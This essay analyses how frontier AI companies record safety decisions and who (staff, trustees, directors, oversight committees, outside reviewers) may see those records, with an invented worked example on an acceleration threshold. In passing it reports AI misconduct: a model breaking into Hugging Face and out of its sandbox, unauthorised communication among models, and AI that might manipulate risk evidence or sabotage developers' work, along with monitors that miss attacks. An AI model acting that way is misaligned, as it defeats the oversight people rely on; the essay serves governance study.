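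Experiments are a better test of whether the documents help. For *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents* (1996), Karsenty gave professional designers an unfamiliar design and a record of the reasons for it. The designers asked many questions about those reasons, but the record contained answers to only about two in five of their questions. Its writers had not predicted what a newcomer would want to know.

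*Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) reports a controlled experiment in which 50 master's students made decisions about a software design after its requirements changed. They made better decisions when they could use the recorded reasons for the design, and were no less efficient. A new member of a safety group is in a similar position when they inherit a decision and must judge whether it still holds. But the students were working on a small exercise, with no commercial pressure and nobody's reputation at stake.

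None of this research tested AI safety records. It gives reasonable support for recording reasons, especially where circumstances are likely to change, and weaker support for recording everything. Karsenty's result suggests that writers should start from the questions a successor will ask.

### What a usable record contains

A usable record begins with the exact question the group answered. "Astra review" is a poor heading because it could refer to further training, internal use or public release. A better one would be "Are the safeguards sufficient to release Astra to paying customers?" Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as at release, so a vague heading could lead a successor to confuse approval for development with approval for release.

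The record should also state which version of the framework was in force. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so a note from that period that a model "complies with the policy" could refer to any of the five. The company promises to log changes and keep the current version online, but it does not promise to keep old versions online, so the safest practice is to copy the relevant clause into the record.

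OpenAI's staff must also state which framework they applied. The OpenAI governance framework covers the company's released models but only some internal uses, while the Preparedness Framework has its own scope. Constantin reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Someone reading a decision from that month will want to know whether the group followed the published text, a draft of the new one or its own judgment.

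The evidence should include the model version, the test version, the settings, the result and the uncertainty. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The record should give the threshold and the date when staff chose it. Otherwise a successor cannot rule out that somebody changed the threshold after seeing the result.

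Records need to describe baselines with the same care. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model can cause a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain this for several months. Anyone applying that test in 2028 will need to know how long OpenAI thought that much progress took in 2024 and how it measured progress.

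The record should also identify any evidence produced or analysed by an AI system, and who checked it. Anthropic expects that by the time AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate evidence. If a successor later learns that a particular model was deceptive, the record would show which old conclusions to recheck.

People often leave out the options they rejected because those options no longer seem interesting by the end of a meeting. But they can matter later, when somebody wants to save money. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. According to Constantin, this adds about 20% to the computing cost, and the company now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Some future manager will surely propose checking fewer tokens.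 If the original team tried that and missed attacks, a sentence about it would spare the manager from repeating the mistake. The manager should also be able to find out if the team never tried it.

The reasons then connect the evidence to the choice, as in "We approved release because the monitor caught 97 of 100 test attacks, and the other three needed access that customers will not have." If customers later get that access, anyone can see that the reason no longer holds. A reason like "The test results were reassuring" is too vague to give a reader anything to disagree with.

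Dissenting members should write their own objections, because a majority is likely to understate an argument it rejected. The group should reply, and the dissenter should say what evidence would change their mind. Some people will object only anonymously. An unsigned objection is much better than none, though it is harder for a successor to follow up.

The conditions are the facts that must stay true for the decision to make sense. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. It is not publicly known whether anyone had written that assumption down. If the file had stated "we are not monitoring this model because it cannot break out of its test environment", any sign that the model could break out would have cast doubt on the decision. Writing down the assumption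 might not have prevented the breach, but it would have given staff something specific to check.

Some conditions can change even if the company does nothing. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. If a competitor withdraws a dangerous model or improves its protections, an argument that relied on that model's risk becomes weaker.

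The record should also name a finding that would reverse the decision, or at least reopen it, because a condition does not make anyone act. The group should state the finding as a number or an observable event where it can. It should assign the job of watching for that finding to a post, such as the RSO, rather than to a person, who may leave.

Finally, the record should show who wrote it, who approved it and who was absent, along with the date of the decision and the date of writing. If there is a gap between the two dates, the writers may already have known how things turned out. OpenAI has a fast track for urgent risks, where writing a full record could cause a dangerous delay. In those cases, the group could write three or four sentences on the day and a longer account within a week, and keep both.

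### An invented example

A short record can leave out a lot, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development shows. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also counts the threshold as met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research.

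Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic only if it observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than, for example, more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

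In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two normal years, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81. A reader could easily double 9 and get 18 instead.

If progress runs at r times the baseline rate, the yearly gain is 9 to the power r, so r is the logarithm of the observed gain divided by the logarithm of 9. An 18-fold gain is twice the baseline gain, but it means progress ran at only about 1.3 times the baseline rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

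The following case and its numbers are invented. A group of five at Anthropic estimates that the past year brought a 42-fold gain, which on a logarithmic scale is 1.7 times the baseline of a 9-fold gain per year. The group's range for this multiple is 1.3 to 2.2, which corresponds to a gain of 17-fold to 126-fold. Four members conclude that the company has not reached the threshold. The fifth argues that AI tools were already helping researchers during the baseline years, and that without this help a normal year would have brought only a 6-fold gain. Measured against a 6-fold baseline, the same 42-fold gain is 2.1 times the baseline rate.

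The group writes this record:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Has AI progress reached the "dramatic acceleration" threshold? |
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4; copy of the clause attached |
| Evidence | 42-fold gain in the past year; 9-fold baseline; 1.7 times baseline, range 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Options rejected | Treating the threshold as met because the range includes 2.0; postponing the decision for three months |
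| Reasons | The best estimate is below 2.0, and most of the range is too |
| Dissent | One member: the baseline includes years with significant AI help and should be 6-fold, which gives 2.1 |
| Conditions | The 9-fold baseline is sound; AI's share of research work does not rise sharply |
| Finding that reopens the decision | Any later estimate of 2.0 or more; the RSO must reconvene the group within 14 days |
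| Names and date | Five names, the RSO's approval, and the dates of the meeting and of writing |

The official minutes contain one line: "Threshold not met."

A year later all five have moved on, and a successor measures 2.1. From the full record, she knows that the RSO must reconvene the group within 14 days, and she can check whether her figure is comparable with the old one. If she used the 9-fold baseline, 2.1 means a yearly gain of about 101-fold, well over twice what the first group found. If she used a 6-fold baseline, it means about 43-fold, almost no change. In that case she has adopted the dissenter's baseline, and the new group must first decide which baseline is right.

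She would also notice that 2.1 falls inside the original range. Even if she used the same baseline, progress might not have sped up as much as it seems, because the first estimate could have been too low. The company might already have been past the threshold when the first group met. If so, someone should review the decisions that relied on the group's answer.

The full record also lets her spot a mistake. Anthropic's test covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, but the group measured only the past year. If the group had good reason to expect the rate to pass 2.0 soon, its answer might have been wrong even though its estimate of 1.7 was sound.

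With only the one-line minute, she can still see that 2.1 is more than 2.0 and raise the alarm, as a conscientious person would. But she cannot tell whether the earlier estimate was 1.1 or 1.9, which baseline the group used or whether anyone disagreed. Colleagues who would prefer not to cross the threshold could call her result a measurement error, and she would have no earlier number to compare it with. She might spend weeks reconstructing the old estimate from raw data, if the data still exist, and would have to guess which choices the group had made.

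### The form of the record and the cost of writing it

Minutes take little effort to write and show who attended and what they approved, but they are usually a poor place for a technical argument. A narrative memo is better for that because it has room for rejected options, and the writer can explain a decision to hold a model back as easily as a decision to release it. However, fluent writing can hide a missing step in the argument.

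A safety case makes missing steps easier to find. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties the case's argument to the particular setting in which people will use the system. This helps a successor see, for example, that if the argument assumes a model has no internet access, connecting the model to the internet takes it outside the case.

The structure also shows which conclusions depend on which evidence. OpenAI's framework lists claims that could support an argument about a misaligned model, for example that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own, or that human and AI oversight would detect and prevent harm. It suggests ways to test each claim. Someone who later discovers that a monitor misses attacks can find every argument that relied on it.

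But a safety case is an argument for one conclusion, that the system is safe enough. It suits a decision to go ahead, but it is awkward for explaining why the company stopped or chose one set of protections over another. It also takes a lot of work. The OpenAI guidelines for training, as 卜 reports them, call for a case that covers how staff trained the model to behave, contained it and monitored it in real time.

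The best default is a memo of about two pages with the entries in the table above. For the most dangerous models, the company should attach a safety case. The minutes should record the approval and identify the exact version of each document, so that nobody can later replace the memo with a tidier one without contradicting the minutes.

If a memo takes its author four hours and five colleagues half an hour each to check, it takes six and a half working hours in total. That is little time for a frontier AI company to spend on a major release, but far too much to spend on every security alert, where one sentence on why somebody called it a false alarm should usually be enough. A full memo is most worthwhile when a decision would be hard to undo or depends on an assumption that may soon be wrong.

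Longer records have less obvious drawbacks too. People who expect a hostile reader may write less honestly or move the real discussion to a phone call. They may fill a long template with standard phrases that explain nothing, and a busy successor may not read past the first page. Authors can reduce this last problem by starting with the decision and the finding that would reverse it.

Letting AI assemble the test results and version numbers in these memos seems sensible, but whoever made the decision should write the paragraph explaining the reasons, even if it is less polished. A language model can easily produce a plausible justification that nobody in the room had in mind, and a successor would then defend or attack an argument that had nothing to do with the decision.

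### Why activity logs do not preserve reasons

Memos might seem unnecessary if a company could log everything its staff and models do. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan would cover much of this activity by having AI search central logs of all critical development work.

The plan is a good way to catch security threats and misconduct. An AI system can read far more log entries than a security team, and a central store makes it harder for an insider to hide by spreading activity across several systems. Logs would also help fill gaps in the evidence in a decision record. If a memo gives a test score without the settings, a complete log should show which version of the test ran, on which model and when.

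A log of events may not show the reasons for a decision. Suppose a log shows that an engineer ran a biology test at 2 p.m., that the model scored just below the danger level, and that the RSO approved release at 5 p.m. The RSO may have concluded that the score was safely low, or may have thought the test was worthless and relied on an outside expert's opinion. The log would be the same in both cases, but if researchers later found a flaw in the test, it would undermine only the decision based on the score.

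Rejected options are even harder to recover, because a test nobody ran or a safeguard nobody built may leave no entry. If the company's logs include messages and meeting notes, an AI system could search them for clues, and it might often guess correctly. But its answer would be an inference about what people thought, and the people who could confirm it may have left.

The tamper-proof transcripts that OpenAI plans to keep of its AI agents' actions have the same limit. They could show in detail how an agent got out of a sandbox, but not why the people in charge had considered the sandbox good enough. The nuclear plants' owners similarly had a complete physical record of what the builders had done, but still had to work out why they had done it.

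## What staff, directors and trustees may see

The successor in the invented example could do her job because she had the full record, not just the one-line minute. No framework guarantees that someone in her position would have it. Anthropic and OpenAI show each group of insiders a different part of the file, usually after the decision, and management usually chooses which part.

Company directors are the main exception, because Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, lets them inspect their company's files. But Anthropic's trustees are not directors, and the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits on the board of the nonprofit, not of the company that builds the models. So the people with the most specific duty to oversee safety have weaker rights to read the records than ordinary company directors.

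### Staff at Anthropic

In its safety policy, Anthropic commits to sharing each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with everyone who has regular security clearance. All full-time employees also get the complete Frontier Safety Roadmap, while the public sees only a redacted version.

The 200 readers act as a check on the company's redactions. Anthropic points out that they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge the risk. With that many readers, it would be hard to hide a serious omission from everyone. But the policy does not specify who picks the 200 or what expertise they need, and their number would be less reassuring if most of them helped write the report.

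Under the policy, directors and trustees receive the internal feedback and the executives' decision, but employees do not. Employees who comment on a draft see it before the decision, while everyone else waits for the final version. An engineer who criticised a passage in the draft can check whether it changed in the final report, but she has no right to know what the chief executive thought of her comment or whether colleagues made the same one.

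An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach can also ask about it informally. The company added this option to its noncompliance policy in February 2026 and published the change in March. It suits someone who has read only the redacted report and wants to ask a question without making an accusation. In its summary of the change, Anthropic does not mention any right to see documents in reply.

Reading a report does not give an employee permission to publish it. Anthropic promises not to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public through non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticising a company. That promise does not cover confidentiality. An engineer could tell a newspaper that the report understates the risk, but quoting a redacted passage would probably breach her contract, unless a whistleblower law protected her.

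### Staff at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The framework does not give them a right to the full reports, the group's reasoning or leadership's decision. OpenAI sets no deadline for providing the summary, so employees could receive it after the model is released.

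The company can also withhold "highly sensitive information", and the framework does not specify who decides what qualifies. Some limit is reasonable. When Astra found two unreported software flaws during testing, circulating the details before they were fixed would have been reckless. But the most dangerous models will tend to have the most sensitive files, so staff may learn least about the most important decisions. An employee who thinks the company has withheld too much can raise a concern about how it is applying the framework, but there is no separate appeal.

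For models with High capabilities, OpenAI requires its security findings, repairs and main audit figures to go periodically to "internal stakeholders", so some staff should receive this information without requesting it. OpenAI does not define who these stakeholders are.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a good reason to limit access, because anyone who can read everything can also leak it. OpenAI restricts access to data by job and need to know. In 2024 Anthropic planned several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, to protect assets such as its training techniques.

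Even so, Anthropic's default is better. People rarely request a document unless they suspect something is wrong, and an employee who requests one reveals her suspicion to her managers. OpenAI could send its summaries to all staff, with the same redactions it would make for someone who requested them, at almost no extra risk.

### Anthropic's board and trustees before and after a decision

The directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) get their papers "promptly" after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve a Risk Report. The policy does not specify whether the report they get is unredacted, but it presumably is, because either body can declare that the public version omits too much.

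The executives may already have released the model by the time the directors and trustees see the report. The directors and trustees can still object, but a model that customers are using is harder to withdraw than one still awaiting approval. They see the report in time to stop a release only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, because both bodies must then approve the release. This gives them leverage that the policy does not mention. For example, a trustee can withhold approval until she has seen the raw test results or an outside expert's comments.

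The trustees' separate approval matters because the board's vote may be a weak check. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the board had seven seats in early October. The Trust was entitled to fill four of them, but one of those four was vacant, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. If the three Trust-elected directors had opposed a report and the other three directors had supported it, the chief executive could have approved it twice, once as an executive and once with the casting vote.

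Since April 2026 Anthropic has also had to brief the trustees regularly on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. These briefings cover plans, so trustees may hear about a model well before anyone decides to release it, which could make the briefings more useful than the finished report. The policy sets no timetable and does not require anything in writing, so a trustee who joined later might find no record of what earlier trustees had heard. Version 3.2, which added the briefings, also gave the trustees a veto over who carries out any external review they request.

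The Trust holds a special Class T share, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company must also give it advance notice of certain corporate actions. loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Trustees then know what is about to happen, but the notice need not include the analysis behind it.

### Whether trustees can open the files

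Anthropic's safety policy does not give trustees a right to inspect minutes, drafts, test data or messages. They receive what the company sends, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can refuse requests for more without breaching the policy.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested and the Trust as having authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it does not mention access to records. The trust agreement is the document most likely to settle whether trustees may see the records. In early October, loops complained that the agreement was still secret, but Anthropic had filed it as an exhibit by the end of the month, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anyone advising a trustee should start with the agreement, because it could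 give trustees access that the safety policy leaves out.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from the Wall Street Journal, describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. Under the safety policy, trustees can directly block the choice of an external reviewer or a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. To block most other decisions, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected.

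Threatening to replace directors would be a drastic way for a trustee to obtain a memo, because it would mean threatening to change control of one of the world's most valuable companies. The threat might work if management had refused to provide something important, but trustees could not use it regularly.

The trustees' powers are also not permanent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the arrangement, explains that a supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and that the size of the required supermajority grows over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that after the listing the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the Trust. Trustees who want to press hard for documents might therefore have to consider how the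 founders would react.

The trustees can speak publicly in Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report (2026), which ends with about two pages of commentary by the Trust. If the company refused them a file they considered essential, they could say so there. A single sentence would probably embarrass the company enough to discourage it from refusing.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as chair of the newly independent SSC. OpenAI (2025) told governments in February that a delay the committee ordered could last until its safety concerns were resolved.

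The Preparedness Framework, published two months later, gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. Visibility into a process might mean only a diagram of who reviews what, with no test results. The power to require information is much stronger, and the framework gives leadership no grounds for refusing. But the committee can use that power only "as necessary" for the board's oversight, which leaves room to dispute what is necessary.

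Under the framework, only the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI wrote that rule when the nonprofit's board was the only one that mattered. The business now has its own board, and the 2025 text does not distinguish between the two. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, so "the Board" presumably still means the nonprofit's board.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. Kolter chairs the committee, but he was under oath, and the campaign quoting him is critical of OpenAI and has no reason to flatter it. The framework does not specify whether the SSC reviews a decision before or after the release,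 but the committee must see at least some of the evidence beforehand if it requests delays.

### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its October 2025 restructuring, because both supervise charities and a charity controlled the business. Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection with conditions.

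Jennings's conditions kept the SSC at the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. They gave the committee authority to review safety practices across the company and to require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which lets the committee review decisions but leaves reversing them to the board.

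The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the corporation that runs the business, but he attends all meetings of that board and its committees as an observer. He gets everything the corporation regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety and security, at the same time they do. This right is generous, but it covers only what management gives the directors, so it would not get him a troubling test result that they never received.

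The Foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair of the SSC, did not sit on the corporation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed as a director Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. His appointment appears to meet the condition about a month before the deadline. The Delaware terms describe in detail the papers the chair may see but not those a second observer may see, so Christiano's access may depend on a separate arrangement.

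Delaware's attorney general gets narrower access for herself. OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance. That would include a plan to weaken the SSC, but the notice clause does not entitle her to the committee's minutes or a model's test results. To get those, she would have to ask for them or use her office's powers to investigate charities.

The terms also protect the SSC if the company rewrites its own rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG recommends changes and leadership makes the final decision, so executives could use the rewrite that Constantin reported to edit the paragraph that lets the committee demand information from them. It would be much harder for the company to withdraw from conditions it accepted from two attorneys general.

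### OpenAI Ireland's board

OpenAI Ireland Limited formally provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the Irish company's directors oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". Management must present material framework updates to them and to the SSC.

Management presents the updates "for oversight" and does not ask for approval. The framework does not list any reports on individual models that the Irish directors receive, or give the directors a power like the SSC's to demand them.

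The Irish directors' company is responsible for complying with the EU Code of Practice, but most of the tests, memos and safety staff are presumably in San Francisco. The directors could ask their American colleagues for a file, and a sensible colleague would send it. But if someone refused, the published framework would not help the directors get it. A written agreement between the two companies would easily solve this, and one may already exist.

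### A Delaware director's right to inspect

Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job of director. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order access. The company then has the burden of proving that the director's purpose is improper.

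Directors have a true inspection right. Suppose an outside expert warns Anthropic against a release, and the chief executive and the RSO do not forward the comment. If a trustee asks for it, they can refuse without breaking the policy. But if a director asks for it to judge whether the company handled a risk properly, they would need a very good argument to refuse, because that is part of her job.

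In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a dispute at Morgans Hotel Group, the Court of Chancery held that a company generally cannot keep its lawyers' advice from a director who was serving when the lawyers gave it. The court described three exceptions, which apply if the director agreed to a restriction in advance, if the board openly formed a special committee that takes its own confidential advice, or if the director and the company became such clear opponents that the director could no longer expect to share its lawyers. A court can also attach conditions to a director's access, which for an AI company might mean reading a file in a secure room without taking copies.

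Delay is a bigger problem, because these cases can take months even though the court treats them as urgent. OpenAI launched Astra two days after publishing its account of the model's final tests. A director who was refused access that week would have won it long after the launch. In practice, the right works mainly because company lawyers know they would probably lose in court. It also cannot give a director a document that was never written or has already been deleted.

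The statute covers only directors, not LTBT trustees, who elect directors, or observers, who attend the meetings. Kolter and Christiano are directors of the Foundation, so they should be able to inspect its records, including the SSC's own minutes. The test results and internal memos probably belong to the corporation, where the two are only observers, so to see those they would have to rely on the SSC's power to require information. A Foundation director who also sits on the corporation's board has the statutory right at both.

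The committee's chair is more independent because he does not sit on the corporation's board. But this also means he lacks a director's right to inspect the corporation's files, which is the strongest right to read them. The attorneys general could have fixed this by giving him the same right.

Anthropic's trustees may be able to get the information through a director. The court in *Kalisman* also accepted that when everyone understands a director to represent a particular shareholder, that shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. The Trust is a shareholder and elects most of the board, so a trustee could ask one of those directors to inspect a file and share it. Anthropic could reply that the directors serve the whole company and do not represent the Trust, and neither side would be certain to win. The Trust could also try to use the separate inspection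 right that shareholders have, which is narrower than a director's.

### The rights side by side

"Silent" again means that the published texts have no clause on the point.

| Reader | Arrives automatically | Available on request | Grounds for refusal | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | Final Risk Report, unredacted for at least 200 people; full Roadmap | Informal answers about possible breaches | Clearance level | After the decision, except for those who comment on a draft |
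| Anthropic directors | Decision, Risk Report and internal feedback; quarterly noncompliance updates | Company records, under Delaware law | Improper purpose; some legal advice | After, unless marginal risk plays a major role |
| Anthropic trustees | Decision, Risk Report and internal feedback; briefings; notice of some corporate actions | External review; safety policy silent on files | Silent | After, unless marginal risk plays a major role; briefings may come before |
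| OpenAI staff | Some security findings, for "internal stakeholders" | Summary of test results and SAG recommendation | Highly sensitive information | Silent |
| SSC | "Visibility into processes"; material changes to the governance framework | Reports and information from leadership | Silent, but the request must be necessary for oversight | At least sometimes before release |
| SSC chair, as observer | Papers regularly sent to the corporation's directors, and other safety information they get | Silent | Silent | Same time as the directors |
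| OpenAI Group directors | Silent | Company records, under Delaware law | Improper purpose; some legal advice | Silent |
| OpenAI Ireland directors | Material changes to the governance framework | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### Whether briefings are enough

There is a reasonable case that overseers should rely on briefings rather than read the files themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is long even without the test logs behind it. The trustees are chosen for their judgment and breadth of experience. In July, Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, giving trustees thousands of raw transcripts would achieve little, and an hour's explanation from an expert would be far more useful.

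Opening files also has drawbacks. Each additional reader could leak them. Staff may write less frankly if they expect a trustee to read their first drafts. And the SSC seems to have delayed two models by asking for information and acting on the answers, which suggests that well-informed overseers can do a lot without searching the files themselves.

Briefings are limited because the person giving them chooses what to include. In May 2015, for example, managers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, briefed a board committee on employees who had broken the rules to meet sales targets, such as by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. According to an investigation that the bank's independent directors published in 2017, committee members left believing that the bank had dismissed about 230 people. They learned in September 2016, when regulators announced settlements, that the figure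 over several years was about 5,300. The independent directors had an obvious interest in blaming management, but the gap between the two numbers is too large to disregard.

The Wells Fargo directors needed the personnel department's own count of dismissals instead of a presentation about it, but they did not need to search the bank's files. Similarly, an overseer who hears that a safety group approved a feature should be able to ask for the signed approval, as a director reportedly did in the disputed case of GPT-4.

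Honest briefings can also miss problems that the people giving them don't know about. OpenAI's leadership could not have warned the SSC about the models' unauthorised communication in May 2026, because nobody had explained its significance to them. The committee could not have asked for the relevant document either, because it did not know there was anything to ask for. It might have found the problem by picking a few of that month's security alerts at random and asking who had followed them up. The chance of picking the right one would have been small, but teams that know any alert may be checked have a reason to deal with all of them properly.

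Briefings should remain the main source of information, but overseers also need to be able to name a document and get the original, and to pick a few files that nobody has prepared for them. Anthropic could give its trustees this power by adding one sentence to its policy, and OpenAI could do the same for the SSC. Most trustees and committee members could not tell from a test log whether the test was any good, so they would also need a technical adviser who does not report to the executives.

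## What outside reviewers and auditors may see

Outside experts can supply the technical judgment that most directors and trustees lack, and can check a company's claims for people who will never see its files. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let such experts work inside the company. These experts see records that outsiders rarely saw before, but the companies still choose which records to share and can keep evidence out of what the experts publish.

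### Three jobs that need different records

People use the word "audit" for three jobs at AI companies. A reviewer judges whether the reasoning in a risk report supports its conclusion. A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedure. An embedded assessor works inside the company for a time and examines the models or safeguards directly, with agreed access to internal material.

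Suppose a company approves a model because a monitor catches nearly every attack. The reviewer needs the unredacted report and the test results behind it. The auditor needs the dated sign-offs, the staff's comments and proof that both reached the board, but doesn't need to understand the monitor. The assessor needs the monitor, its logs, a model to attack it with and time with the engineers who run the monitor.

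Executives may sign every form on time for a release that rests on a worthless test, or skip a required step before a release that is safe. When a company announces that outsiders have checked its work, it helps to ask what they checked: whether the company followed its procedures, whether its safety judgment was sound, or both.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes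 that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, as auditors do in other industries.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that this is premature. AI companies do not usually make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, she writes, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather see the evidence published than rely on an evaluator's private judgment. Her objection is strong for reviewers and assessors, who must interpret difficult evidence. It matters much less for compliance auditors, because checking whether an officer signed a report before the model was released requires no new science.

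### When Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed

Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if people who read only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

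Management has much more control over the threshold condition than over the redaction condition. The company itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each declare a report significantly redacted. Executives therefore cannot block a review by insisting that they removed nothing important.

The reviewer gets the Risk Report with only the redactions Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The policy explicitly forbids removing a passage just because it is sensitive. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers by subject, as long as at least one of them sees each section.

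But the policy entitles the reviewer only to the report, not to the underlying test data, earlier drafts or the internal feedback that goes to the directors and trustees. Anthropic says only that it "expects" to spend some time answering follow-up questions. If a reviewer asks for the staff comments on a doubtful passage, the company can refuse without breaking the policy.

The review also comes late. Executives normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the trustees, and Anthropic sends it to the reviewer within a week of that submission. Anthropic then asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments could appear more than five weeks after the decision, even if everyone keeps to the timetable. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and trustees consider a report, which would be a considerable improvement.

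Reviewers must keep confidential information out of their published comments, including intellectual property, national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also assess whether the stated reasons for redactions are convincing and whether any removed passage matters to a disagreement they have with the report. The second assessment is especially useful because it shows readers where an argument depends on redacted material.

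### What earlier reviewers received

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments before this rule existed. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, along with other materials. METR (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

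An unredacted report can still leave out most of the evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section cited a survey of how staff used AI models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could speed up greatly before AI could fully automate it.

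Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material only because it was working with Anthropic on other projects, an advantage a new reviewer would not have had. Anthropic could fix this by promising to give reviewers the evidence a report cites as well as the report itself.

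Voluntary reviews can also have weaker terms than mandatory ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. Still, a veto goes well beyond the confidentiality limits in the policy, and the public could not easily learn of a review that a company had suppressed.

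### What follows from the November 10 statement

In an amended S-1 filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. An expectation is enough to meet the threshold, and Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The last Risk Report came out in August, so the next should appear by February 2027, and it seems to meet the first condition for a mandatory review. Anthropic could dispute this because the threshold describes how fast the company is progressing, while "highly capable" describes a model. It could argue that it expects future models to cause the acceleration and that none of its current models is highly capable. This argument would be weak, because the policy states that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition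 of highly capable models.

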